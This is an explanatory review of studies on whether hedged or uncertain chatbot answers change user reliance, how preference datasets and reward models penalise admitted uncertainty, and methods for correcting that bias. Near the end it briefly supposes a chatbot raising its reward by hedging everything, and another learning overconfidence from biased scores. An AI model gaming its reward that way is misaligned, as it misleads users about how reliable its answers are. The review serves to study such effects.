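In a 2026 conference paper, *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen and Do found no evidence that a hesitant tone helped students reject a wrong AI answer. They gave 151 students at Hanoi Open University a reading question with four options, along with a wrong AI answer and a misleading explanation. Students who read the AI answer in a hesitant tone were no more accurate than those who read it in an assertive one (*p* = 0.906). The test was only for an improvement, so a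 *p* that high means the hesitant group did somewhat worse. A test for a difference in either direction would give a *p* of about 0.19, so there is no good evidence of harm either.

This is weaker evidence against hedges than it seems. The two groups had 79 students between them, and each student answered a single question. Having four options also made a gain in accuracy harder to achieve, because a student who rejected the wrong answer still had three left to choose from, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants automatically got the right answer by rejecting a wrong one. And since the AI was never right, the study couldn't detect underreliance.

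Its before-and-after groups are more informative, though they saw only the assertive answer. Of 42 students who answered before and after reading the AI's reply, 15 were right before and 9 after, so at least 6 abandoned a correct answer. The number choosing the AI's wrong option rose from 17 to 27. The students' confidence in their own answers didn't change significantly, so a questionnaire about confidence would have missed this large change in behaviour.

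In May 2026, Villavicencio and colleagues reused much of Kim and colleagues' design with 192 American graduates who had used language models before. There were four groups of 48. Participants again answered eight medical questions, and the AI was right on half. One group saw no signal of uncertainty, and each of the others saw one of the three kinds described earlier: one bar for the whole answer, a diagram scoring each argument, or shading on individual words.

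Word shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about 6 points when the AI was right and by 6 to 11 points when it was wrong, depending on which of the paper's two sets of estimates one uses. This is the reverse of the pattern in the invented table. People accepted more of the AI's answers, right and wrong, and their accuracy stayed at about 65%. Perhaps marking only a few words in red makes the rest look safe.

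The diagram didn't change agreement, but it reduced outside checking. People who saw it clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no signal, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without leaving the page. Another possibility is that a tidy chart of arguments made people think the checking had already been done. One participant did skip checking because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". The accuracy results don't show which explanation is right, because accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the four groups (62% to 66%).

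The bar, the diagram and the coloured words differed in appearance and in the uncertainty estimates they drew on, as well as in detail, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail. The estimates were the model's own, and such estimates are often overconfident. If they seldom pointed to the errors, no display could have helped much.

The puzzle experiment in *Referential Uncertainty* varied where the hedges went and recorded whether people would accept each move. The three groups below all read a precise description of the piece the AI had placed.

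| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 79% | 57% |
| Hedges added only to wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

Hedges that always marked a real error reduced overreliance by 21 points, with little downside. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty reduced it by only 7 points, and people rejected many more right moves, although the differences between this group and the description-only group weren't statistically significant. The AI was right on only 36% of these moves, which makes any hedge look more useful than it would with a more accurate AI. If the AI were right 80% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, the model's own hedges would reduce the share of sound decisions from 71% to 58%.

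### Outside the laboratory

Experiments show people an answer and ask for a decision, whereas in ordinary use people can ignore the hedge, ask a follow-up question or close the window. In logs of real conversations, Biswas and Lin found 368,644 cases in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified 28.7% of these replies as questioning the answer, either by asking for support or by disputing it.

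Uncertain wording made little difference to how users responded. After allowing for topic, model, answer length and several other factors, the ratio of users who asked for support to users who carried on was 10% higher when the answer contained such wording. The ratio of users who disputed the answer to users who carried on was only 4% higher. In conversations about technical problems, users asked for support more often after a hedge but disputed the answer less often, which suggests that they took the hedge as a reason to investigate.

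These figures can't show that hedges cause checking, because the questions that lead a model to hedge may be the ones people would check anyway. The true effect could also be much larger than the figures suggest. Biswas and Lin found hedges by matching lists of phrases, and one chatbot, Grok, used such phrases in 62% of its answers, so users may have stopped noticing them. The logs also don't record checks made outside the chat. Suppose Maria reads a hedge about grapefruit juice and phones her pharmacist. If she then types another question, she counts as accepting the answer, and if she doesn't, she isn't in the data at all. Kim and colleagues saw web searches rise by 11 points after a first-person hedge, and a chat log would not have recorded those searches.

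Whether people check an answer also depends on how easy it is to check. Only 1.3% of the answers in the logs contained a web address, although the saved records may have lost some sources. Experiments that place links beside every answer make checking much easier. Checking is also concentrated in certain conversations. In conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the most sceptical tenth of users questioned more than 70% of the answers, so an average describes few people well.

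A hedge may also fail to change behaviour when something other than trust drives it. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who compared explanations of electrical engineering by humans and by AI. The students trusted teaching assistants and doubted the AI, yet they avoided the assistants because they were afraid of looking foolish or being a nuisance. They used the AI constantly because it was private and always available. One student who thought it was terrible at maths said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

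Eight students from one field can't show how common this is, and the researchers relied on the students' own accounts of their habits. But it would explain why a hedge can lower trust without changing reliance. These students already expected errors, so telling them that an answer might be wrong adds little unless they also learn which part to doubt or where else to get help. Pal and colleagues suggest that when an AI system expresses uncertainty, it should direct the student to human help, for example by drafting a question for a teaching assistant.

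### Signs of a faulty test

What a study can show depends on which answers the researchers hedged. Participants who notice that hedges are random are right to ignore them, so a finding that random hedges don't improve accuracy isn't evidence about informative ones. Hedging only the wrong answers makes the hedges more informative than any chatbot's could be. Real hedges are somewhat informative. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models that nobody had asked about their confidence hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. A realistic test with 40 wrong and 40 right answers would put hedges on about 10 of the wrong ones and 4 of the right ones, and researchers could then compare the results with those from better-placed hedges.

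A test can also contain too few wrong answers to measure overreliance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 67% to 52%, the drop in Kim and colleagues' experiment, researchers need roughly 170 judgements of wrong answers in each group, and more if each person gives several. If every participant sees ten answers and one is wrong, each group needs about 170 people, however many right answers they also judge. Including more wrong answers reduces the number of people needed, but participants who keep meeting errors become warier than ordinary users, and caution improves their accuracy more than it would in everyday use. Researchers who do this should report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, so that readers can recalculate accuracy for a system with a realistic error rate.

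Participants should lose something when they make a mistake. Kim and colleagues paid a flat $5, and Villavicencio and colleagues paid by the hour. In the puzzle experiment, people's decisions had no effect on the game. Someone with nothing to lose may accept a doubtful answer to finish sooner or reject it to look careful. Cohen and colleagues used a better method in one of their studies, paying people for each correct answer. Checking an answer should also have a downside, such as taking time from a paid task, because most people with a real question are in more of a hurry than a volunteer with a search box on the screen.

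Finally, a study that reports agreement but not accuracy deserves suspicion. In the invented table, hedges reduced reliance by 10 points and nobody benefited, but a hedge that reduced reliance only on wrong answers could produce the same drop. Raees and Papangelis excluded several studies from their review that measured only agreement, switching or overall accuracy, without separating right advice from wrong. Overall accuracy isn't enough by itself either, because it was 60% in both columns of the table even though one group accepted more wrong answers and the other rejected more correct ones.

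## Inferring the preference from choices between answers

Experiments on reliance need volunteers and questions with known answers. Large public datasets already record people choosing between two chatbot answers to the same prompt, which they often wrote themselves. An analyst can infer how people react to admissions of uncertainty by marking which answer in each pair admits more uncertainty and counting how often people chose it. If the admission made no difference and the answers were otherwise alike, people would choose the more uncertain answer about half the time.

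In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a free toolkit that does this for 40 traits at once. They tried it on 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two AI models and vote for the better answer, using votes from June to August 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled which of the two answers showed more of each trait, or marked the trait as applying to neither or both. The traits included "acknowledges own limitations or uncertainty more" and "makes more confident statements".

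### Relevance, kappa and strength

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator picked one answer over the other. It was 0.27 for admitted uncertainty on the Arena data. In the other 73%, the annotator picked neither, so those votes can't show a preference on this trait.

Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, here compares people's votes with the annotator's labels. The toolkit shuffles the two answers before labelling, so a label would match a vote half the time by chance. If *p* is the share of differing pairs in which people chose the answer with more of the trait, then:

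κ = (*p* − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2*p* − 1

Kappa is 0 if people choose the more uncertain answer half the time and −1 if they never choose it.

Strength is kappa times relevance. Findeis and colleagues prefer it because kappa alone can make a rare trait look important. The trait "being more offensive" had the highest kappa of all 40 traits on the Arena data (0.74), but the annotator saw a difference in only 70 of the 10,000 pairs, so its strength was 0.005.

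For admitted uncertainty, the strength was −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to −0.04. Dividing this by the relevance of 0.27 gives a kappa of about −0.19, which differs from the published −0.18 because of rounding. Since *p* = (1 + κ) / 2, the more uncertain answer was chosen in about 41% of the pairs that differed on the trait. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 39% and 43%.

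In about 270 of every 1,000 pairs, one answer admitted more uncertainty than the other. People chose the more uncertain answer in about 110 of those pairs and the other answer in about 160. Subtracting 160 from 110 and dividing by 1,000 gives the strength of −0.05.

Admitting uncertainty was one of the most discouraged traits, close behind conciseness (−0.09) and an avoidant tone (−0.07). Making more confident statements was among the five most encouraged, at +0.10. Findeis and colleagues use "encouraged" only to mean that a trait and votes are associated, and neither figure proves that the trait caused the votes.

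The same votes give a strength of −0.05, which seems negligible, and a win rate of 41%, which seems like a moderate dislike. Strength is useful for judging how much a trait matters across a whole dataset. The win rate is better for judging how people react when an answer admits uncertainty, because it excludes pairs in which neither answer admits more uncertainty than the other.

### The same trait in three datasets

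Findeis and colleagues also analysed PRISM and a dataset called MultiPref, in which two experts and two non-experts judged each of 10,000 pairs of answers. The win rates below are calculated from the published kappas.

| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Admits more uncertainty** | | | |
| Relevance | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Kappa | −0.18 | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| Strength | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
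| Win rate | 41% | 48% | 53% |
| **Makes more confident statements** | | | |
| Relevance | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Kappa | +0.23 | +0.22 | +0.29 |
| Strength | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Win rate | 62% | 61% | 65% |

The preference for confident statements appears in all three datasets. The win rate is highest in MultiPref. Strength is lowest there, but only because fewer pairs differed in confidence.

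The results for admitted uncertainty are much less consistent. Only the Arena data show a clear tendency to choose against it. The confidence interval for strength runs from −0.03 to 0.00 in PRISM and from 0.00 to 0.02 in MultiPref. The toolkit's evidence that people choose against admissions of uncertainty therefore depends on Arena's visitors.

PRISM's participants favoured confident answers without clearly rejecting uncertain ones. This is possible because an answer can show both traits, for example by stating three facts firmly and then admitting that it doesn't know a fourth. The wording of the uncertainty trait also covers "limitations", so a model that wrote that it had no personal opinions about abortion could count as admitting more uncertainty. Given PRISM's controversial topics, models must have given many such answers, and some participants may have liked them.

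### How much of the dislike is a dislike of refusals

An answer that declines a request usually mentions something the model can't or won't do, so an annotator may well label it as acknowledging limitations. Arena's visitors strongly disliked refusals. In the 7% of pairs where one answer refused more than the other, the kappa was −0.75, so the one that refused more won only about one time in eight. The strength was −0.05, the same as for admitted uncertainty.

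Refusals could therefore account for the whole apparent dislike of admitted uncertainty. Of every 1,000 Arena pairs, about 70 differed in refusal, and the refusing answer won 9 and lost 61. If the annotator labelled all 70 refusing answers as admitting more uncertainty, removing those pairs from the 270 would leave 200, in which the more uncertain answer won about 102 and lost 98.

The same subtraction gives a win rate of about 50% in MultiPref and 60% in PRISM, where refusals were more common. But it assumes that every refusal was also labelled as admitting a limitation, and a blunt refusal to write malware may not admit one. If only half of Arena's refusals had both labels, and they won as often as the other refusals, the win rate for the remaining answers would be about 45%. Findeis and colleagues have published their labels, so another researcher could remove the refusals and recalculate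 the win rates.

Whether to drop refusing answers depends on the question. An answer such as "I don't know who won that match" is an admission of uncertainty and belongs in the count, while a refusal on safety grounds doesn't. The mix of prompts also matters. In MultiPref, refusing answers won about 59% of the time, perhaps because some of the prompts come from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness, where refusing is often the better response.

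### Length, correctness and the annotator

The longer answer won 58% of the time on the Arena data and about 67% in MultiPref. If answers that admit uncertainty are usually shorter, they will lose more often for that reason alone. Suppose people compare a hedged answer with an unhedged one in 1,000 pairs. The hedged answer is longer in 200 pairs and wins 120 of them (60%). It is shorter in the other 800 and wins 320 of them (40%). The hedges have no effect here, because the longer answer wins 60% of the time in both groups, but the hedged answer's overall win rate of 44% would suggest that people dislike hedges.

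An analyst can deal with this by comparing only answers of similar length, or by including length and refusals in a regression:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₁*u* + *b*₂*l* + *b*₃*r*))

Here *u* is 1 if answer A admits more uncertainty, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they don't differ. The difference in length is *l*, and *r* is 1 if only A refuses, −1 if only B does and 0 otherwise. The weight *b*₁ estimates the effect of admitting more uncertainty when the answers don't differ in length or refusal. If *b*₁ were −0.2, people would choose the more uncertain of two otherwise similar answers about 45% of the time.

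Correctness is harder to control for. Models tend to hedge their wrong answers more often than their right ones. At the rates reported in *Wrong with Confidence*, a model that is right half the time would be right in 31% of its hedged answers, compared with 54% of its unhedged ones. Voters who can spot errors would reject many hedged answers because they were wrong, even if the voters didn't mind the hedges. The cleanest solution is to use questions with known answers and look only at pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong.

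Asking a language model which answer is more accurate isn't a good substitute. On the Arena data, the language model annotator tended to label the same answers as more confident and more factually correct. Findeis and colleagues note that this link is probably often real but that the annotator's biases may exaggerate it. If the annotator labels answers as more accurate because they sound confident, controlling for its accuracy labels will remove part of the effect of confidence that the regression is supposed to measure.

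The labels for uncertainty also need checking. Two of the researchers hand-labelled 101 pairs for ten traits, which included confidence but not admitted uncertainty. When the annotator's labels and the combined human labels both showed a difference in confidence, they agreed 84% of the time on which answer was more confident. The two researchers agreed with each other only 67% of the time, so it isn't obvious what the correct labels were.

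Random labelling errors make a preference look weaker than it is. If the annotator picked the wrong side in 16% of pairs at random, a true win rate of 37% would appear as 41%. Systematic errors can make a preference look stronger than it is. For example, if the annotator mistook any poor answer for an uncertain one, people would appear to dislike uncertainty even if they didn't.

Another annotator model might also have produced different results. When Findeis and colleagues compared newer chatbots with GPT-4o, GPT-5.1's strength for confident statements was −0.12 with Gemini's labels and +0.44 with Claude Haiku 4.5's. The results for admitted uncertainty differed less, by at most 0.18. The researchers didn't repeat the analysis of human votes with Claude's labels. A similar study should have people label a few hundred pairs for the trait being studied, and have a second model from another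 company label the full set.

### Why readers can't settle which answer is correct

Using ordinary readers to judge correctness also fails, in this case because tone influences what they notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative in some cases and "cautious, defensive and uncertain" in others. Separate groups of paid online workers rated the answers' quality, marked their errors and rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

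The workers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in answers written without a special instruction, whereas the researchers found fewer. The researchers think the cautious answers had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Anyone who used the workers' judgments to control for correctness would conclude that people avoided the cautious answers because of their errors, even though those answers were more accurate.

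Ratings of assertiveness and quality were correlated at 0.68, but this doesn't show which influenced the other. Raters may have thought an answer was better because it sounded sure, or thought it sounded sure because it was well written. Refusals also make the result harder to interpret, because the cautious instruction raised their share from 3.5% to 24%, and in an earlier part of the study refusals lowered quality ratings more than any other fault, including factual errors. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out when they compared error rates. Another weakness is that the instruction included the word "defensive", which may have made some answers unpleasant to read for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

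If these results apply to chatbot answers generally, people sometimes reject uncertain answers because they misjudge how accurate those answers are. A developer who interpreted those choices as a preference for confidence would then give people something they didn't want.

### From choices to reward models

Reward models are trained on such choices, so they can learn to penalize uncertainty, and chatbots trained with them can learn to avoid expressing it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence of this in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They gave OpenAssistant's public reward model questions such as "What is the capital of X?", each followed by only the opening of an answer. Openings with no sign of confidence or doubt, such as "It's", scored 4.03 on average. Emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86.

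Under the usual formula for converting scores into choices, a lead of 5.89 points predicts that people will prefer the plain opening to the hedged one more than 99% of the time. The choices used to train the reward model were far less lopsided. Zhou and colleagues examined four of its training datasets and found hedges in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, annotators picked hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Training seems to have turned this slight preference for plain texts into a heavy penalty on hedging, although the scores may also reflect that the openings came without answers, unlike normal replies.

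The annotators were biased against hedges, but they did not favor emphatic certainty. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and plain texts beat emphatic ones by 9%. These results match the experiment by Wu and colleagues, where answers without hedges or emphasis changed people's beliefs the most. They are also compatible with the Arena result, because the answer that "makes more confident statements" may be the plain one in a pair where the other hedges.

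In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard questions about capital cities. Plain statements already sounded confident to the participants, who relied on both plain and emphatic openings about 90% of the time. When an answer began with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

Another 25 people played 50 rounds with real answers and learned after each round whether their decision had been right. Every wrong answer carried a hedge and every right one an emphatic phrase. After about 20 rounds, the participants relied on 99% of the emphatic answers and only about 1% of the hedged ones. An analyst who saw only those decisions might conclude that they hated hedges, when they were using them perfectly. (The researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so people in general may learn less well.)

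False confidence had a more lasting effect than false doubt. A third group saw a few wrong answers worded confidently in the first 20 rounds. The wording was reliable again after that, but participants still made the right decision only 86% of the time. A fourth group saw a few right answers worded with hedges early on, and recovered to 98%.

### The ideal ordering of answers

Reward models have become much more accurate since then, but the penalty remains. In a March 2026 paper, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including one that led a public ranking. They first set out how a good reward model should score a correct answer (C), a correct answer with a hedge (C+U), an incorrect answer with a hedge (I+U) and a plain incorrect answer (I):

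C ≥ C+U ≥ I+U ≥ I

Correct answers should always score higher than incorrect ones, and a hedge should lower the score of a correct answer and raise that of an incorrect one. This ordering can teach a chatbot to hedge at the right times, even though it marks down correct answers that admit real doubt. Suppose a plain correct answer scores 3, a hedged correct one 2, a hedged incorrect one 1 and a plain incorrect one 0. If the chatbot has a probability *p* of being right, a plain answer earns 3*p* on average and a hedged one earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, so the chatbot does better by hedging whenever *p* is below 50%. That threshold depends on the gaps between the scores. If a plain incorrect answer scored −3 instead of 0, the chatbot would do better by hedging whenever *p* was below 80%.

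Fein and colleagues tested the ordering with multiple-choice questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, comparing "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". The five reward models usually scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one, except in one of the 20 combinations of model and question set, where the AllenAI model favoured the hedged version 63% of the time. Hedging the *correct* answer reduced the models' accuracy in ranking it above a plain wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

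The table shows simple averages over the four question sets, before and after the correction described below.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beat plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 34% → 46% | 9.4 → −3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% → 60% | 30.6 → −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% → 64% | 23.1 → 1.8 points |
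| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% → 70% | 22.6 → 0.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% → 60% | 27.1 → 0.8 points |

The OpenAssistant model, the one Zhou and colleagues had probed, lost the least accuracy, but it often did little better than chance, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The four newer models are much better at recognising good answers, and they penalised hedges more heavily.

Training a chatbot on such scores discourages hedging, because answers usually score higher when they leave out doubt, whether they are right or wrong.

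### Correcting a reward model

A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and calculates the score from that list. To find the part that represents hedging, Fein and colleagues fed each model hundreds of answers with and without the hedge. They averaged the internal states for each version and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to a length of 1, the difference is a direction, *p*, along which hedged and plain answers differ. They then removed that direction from every internal state *h* before the model calculated its score:

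*h*(corrected) = *h* − α(*p* · *h*)*p*

The product *p* · *h* measures how far the state extends in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. At α = 1, all of it is removed, so the model can no longer use that direction to raise or lower an answer's score. The method requires no retraining.

As the table shows, the correction removed nearly all of the loss in accuracy. It also made the scores depend more on whether the reward model had identified the correct answer. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version on almost all the general-knowledge questions, including 99% of those it got wrong. Afterwards, it scored the plain version higher on 65% of the questions it got right and 34% of those it got wrong.

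But the ideal ordering always puts a plain correct answer above a hedged one, and the correction made the model worse at this. On about a third of the questions it got right, adding a needless hedge now raised the score. A chatbot trained on these scores could learn to hedge too much.

Accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, averaged 70.1% both before and after the correction. When the correction changed which answer a model favoured, the new choice expressed somewhat more uncertainty (GPT-5.1 rated it 3.29 on a ten-point scale, against 2.40 for the old choice). So the correction seems to affect more than the one phrase used to build it.

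Too strong a correction can remove useful information. In another test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked whether a reward model favoured higher confidence on questions it could answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, a full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, a full correction cut it from 0.35 to 0.13, and a half-strength correction left it unchanged.

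Fein and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with the hedging correction, so its effect on real answers is unknown. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did train chatbots, using two other methods. They had found that reward models gave the same answer a higher score when it ended with a high confidence rating, even if the answer was poor. In their first method, they retrained the reward model to favour high ratings on answers people had chosen and low ratings on answers people had rejected.

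Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during the chatbot's training:

adjusted score = *r* + 2(*r* − average)(*s* − 0.5)

Here *r* is the answer's score without the confidence rating, the average comes from recent answers, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Stating high confidence raises the chatbot's score only when its answer is better than average. Suppose the average is 1. A good answer with a score of 3 rises to 4.6 if the stated confidence is 0.9 and falls to 1.8 if it is 0.2. A poor answer with a score of −1 falls to −2.6 at 0.9 and rises to 0.2 at 0.2.

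Both methods improved calibration compared with ordinary training. On school mathematics problems, the first lowered one model's calibration error by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. However, both methods treat a well-liked answer as correct. Hosking and colleagues found that an assertive tone can hide errors from people. If people chose a wrong answer for that reason, the chatbot will learn to state high confidence in the error.

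Correcting a different bias can bring overconfidence back. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot trained with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but also more overconfident and less accurate. Developers who remove one bias therefore need to test for the others again.

Reward models' bias against hedges can change with the training data, so it isn't built in. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model gave hedging more favourable scores after training on pairs whose preferred answers contained more hedges. The correlation between its scores and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. Those preferred answers were also longer, so the test didn't isolate the effect of hedges.

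If a reward model favours hedges, a chatbot can raise its score by hedging everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), an image-captioning system, guarded against this by allowing a certain number of words such as "possibly" and "perhaps", depending on the caption's length. Each one beyond that cut the reward by about 10%. This rule counts hedges without checking whether the doubt is justified, so it could also lower the reward for an honest caption of a blurred photograph.

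Vagueness also differs from admitted uncertainty. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured vague answers more than people did. A vague answer to Maria's question might be "some foods can affect some medicines", which sounds sure but is nearly useless. The answer "grapefruit juice probably raises the level of simvastatin, but I'm not certain" makes a specific claim and admits doubt about it. An analyst who counts both answers as uncertain will mix a trait that reward models tend to overvalue with one that they tend to penalise.

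## Comparing what the same people say and what they reward

In Warren and colleagues' survey, 79% of American chatbot users considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice. When two answers on Chatbot Arena differed in how uncertain they were, visitors chose the more uncertain one only 41% of the time. The two results may differ only because they come from different groups of people. Nobody asked Arena's visitors whether they wanted chatbots to admit uncertainty, and they wrote about whatever they liked, while the survey figure is only about health.

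Statements and choices from a single group can mislead too, if an analyst compares only the totals. Suppose that 80 of 100 people say they want hedges, and that the whole group picks the hedged answer 40% of the time. Either of these patterns would fit:

| | People who want hedges pick the hedged answer | Others pick the hedged answer | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 45% | 20% | 40% |
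| Pattern B | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In pattern A, people's statements predict their choices, although even those who say they want hedges choose plain answers more often. In pattern B, the statements don't predict choices. An analyst can distinguish the patterns only by linking each person's statement to that person's choices.

### Three ways to measure what people reward

In PRISM, the same people filled in the survey and scored the answers, so what they said they wanted can be compared with what they rewarded. When Kirk and colleagues released the data, they reported that people's stated priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing answers. They suspected that the conversations, the models or the design of the task had obscured the relationship.

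In October 2026, Chen and colleagues looked more closely at how people's stated priorities compare with what they reward, using 29,347 scored answers from 1,396 participants. They converted each person's importance ratings for seven qualities, such as being factual or creative, into relative priorities by subtracting that person's average rating and dividing by the spread of their ratings. This was necessary because people rated almost everything as important (helpfulness averaged 89.6 out of 100 and factuality 88.7). The method required dropping 33 people who had rated all seven qualities the same.

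The analysis compares answers that one person scored for one prompt, so generous raters and easy questions can't distort it. In simplified form:

score = conversation average + (β + γ*S*)*x* + effects of other features

Here *x* is how much of a quality an answer has compared with the others in the conversation, and *S* is the person's relative priority for that quality. β is the average reward for the quality, and γ is the extra reward from people who prioritise it more. If people reward what they say they value, γ is positive. A γ of 1 means that an answer with one standard deviation more of the quality gains an extra point out of 100 from someone whose priority for it is one standard deviation higher.

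The result depends on how the analyst measures *x*, and Chen and colleagues tried three ways. The first, a text measure, was a simple count designed to match the survey item. For "factual and informative", they counted numbers and capitalised words, excluding the first word of each sentence. The second, a "lens composite", combined all twelve text features in the study, weighting each by how well it predicted readers' impressions of the quality. The name comes from a psychological model in which people infer hidden qualities from visible cues. The third was a profile of each AI model, built from other participants' ratings of its answers on that quality.

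| How the quality was measured | Average γ over seven qualities | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text measure | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Lens composite | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Profile of the AI model | 0.85 | 0.23 |

People who prioritised a quality gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it, but not to answers that scored higher on the text measure of that quality. An analyst with only the text measures would have concluded that people don't reward what they say they want.

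The profile result doesn't arise only because good models please everyone. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different quality, the average γ fell to −0.06, from 0.93 in an analysis of the profiles alone. The effect is still small. By comparison, one standard deviation of extra length was worth 5.56 points, though the survey had never asked about length.

### Why the link can be weak

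Chen and colleagues consider four explanations, all of which could be partly true. One is that people may lack insight into what drives their judgments. If this were the only explanation, the link should have stayed weak however the researchers measured the qualities, but it didn't.

The analyst may also be measuring the wrong thing, since most of the text measures had little to do with what readers perceived. The count of numbers and capitalised words had an association of only 0.01 with perceived factuality, compared with 0.09 for length. A hedge counter could have the same problem. It would count "I'm not sure", but a reader might think an answer admits uncertainty because it gives a range or lists what to check.

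A third possibility is that the profiles did better for statistical reasons. They average many people's ratings, which removes noise that remains in a measure of one answer. They also correlate strongly with each other (0.92 on average), because people who think a model is good tend to rate it well on everything. After the researchers removed this shared element, γ fell to 0.29 but was still positive.

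Finally, what people reward may depend on the topic. People penalized refusals and disclaimers by 1.18 points less in conversations about controversial subjects than in unguided ones. How much they reward hedges may also vary by topic, as their stated wishes for hedges do, so a single score for someone's preference for hedges could be misleading.

Asking people why they chose an answer doesn't solve these problems. Participants' reasons closely matched the qualities they said they perceived (a standardised association of 0.55) but were almost unrelated to the text features. Someone who says "I chose it because it was factual" may be sincere, even if the answer seemed factual only because it sounded confident. Hosking and colleagues' finding that people notice fewer errors in assertive answers suggests this could be common.

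### Specific requests predicted more

Participants also commented on each conversation in their own words, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. The more often someone asked for shorter answers in other conversations, the less they rewarded length. A one-standard-deviation increase in these requests was associated with a reward for length 0.78 points lower, compared with an average of 5.56. The link remained when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations, so people weren't simply describing the answers they had just scored. Participants' relative priorities for the seven broad qualities didn't predict how much they rewarded length.

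The word rules found only about a fifth of these requests, so the estimate is rough. People's specific comments also did little to help predict their individual choices. A model that ignored personal differences ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, and adding the comments raised this by 0.13 percentage points. The comments were still the only personal information that clearly helped. Adding the importance ratings brought no detectable improvement.

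This suggests that surveys about admitting uncertainty should ask "Do you want the chatbot to write 'I'm not sure' when it has doubts about a medicine?" rather than "Is honesty important?" Nobody has yet shown that answers to the specific question predict whether people choose hedged or unhedged answers.

### None of the twelve features is a hedge

Two of Chen and colleagues' features seem related to hedging, but neither list of phrases contains "I'm not sure", "I don't know" or "probably". "Caution markers" are phrases such as "consult a", "please be careful" and "it is important to note", while "refusal or AI-disclaimer language" includes "as an AI" and "I cannot provide". The hedged answer that Maria rejected, which included advice to check with a pharmacist, would score zero on both.

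Caution markers had almost no association with people's scores (0.05 points, standard error 0.16), while refusals and disclaimers lowered them by 2.14 points. Neither figure estimates how people react to hedges, so the study is relevant to admitted uncertainty only by analogy. It shows that a stated wish can seem irrelevant under one measure and relevant under another, which could also be true of hedges.

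A researcher could study hedging directly in PRISM by identifying which participants asked for AI systems to admit uncertainty, having readers judge which answers do so, and estimating γ for that quality. The results would still be subject to PRISM's limits.

### Scores that change when the answer doesn't

These comparisons assume that people would give roughly the same scores again. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often wouldn't. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their earlier answers. Respondents with no opinion may answer just to be cooperative. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

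One PRISM participant scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because it is hard to imagine what preference the scores could express. In an example closer to hedging, the AI was asked whether Kanye West is a good role model and replied that it had no strong opinion. One participant scored that reply 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers suggest that the reply can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind.

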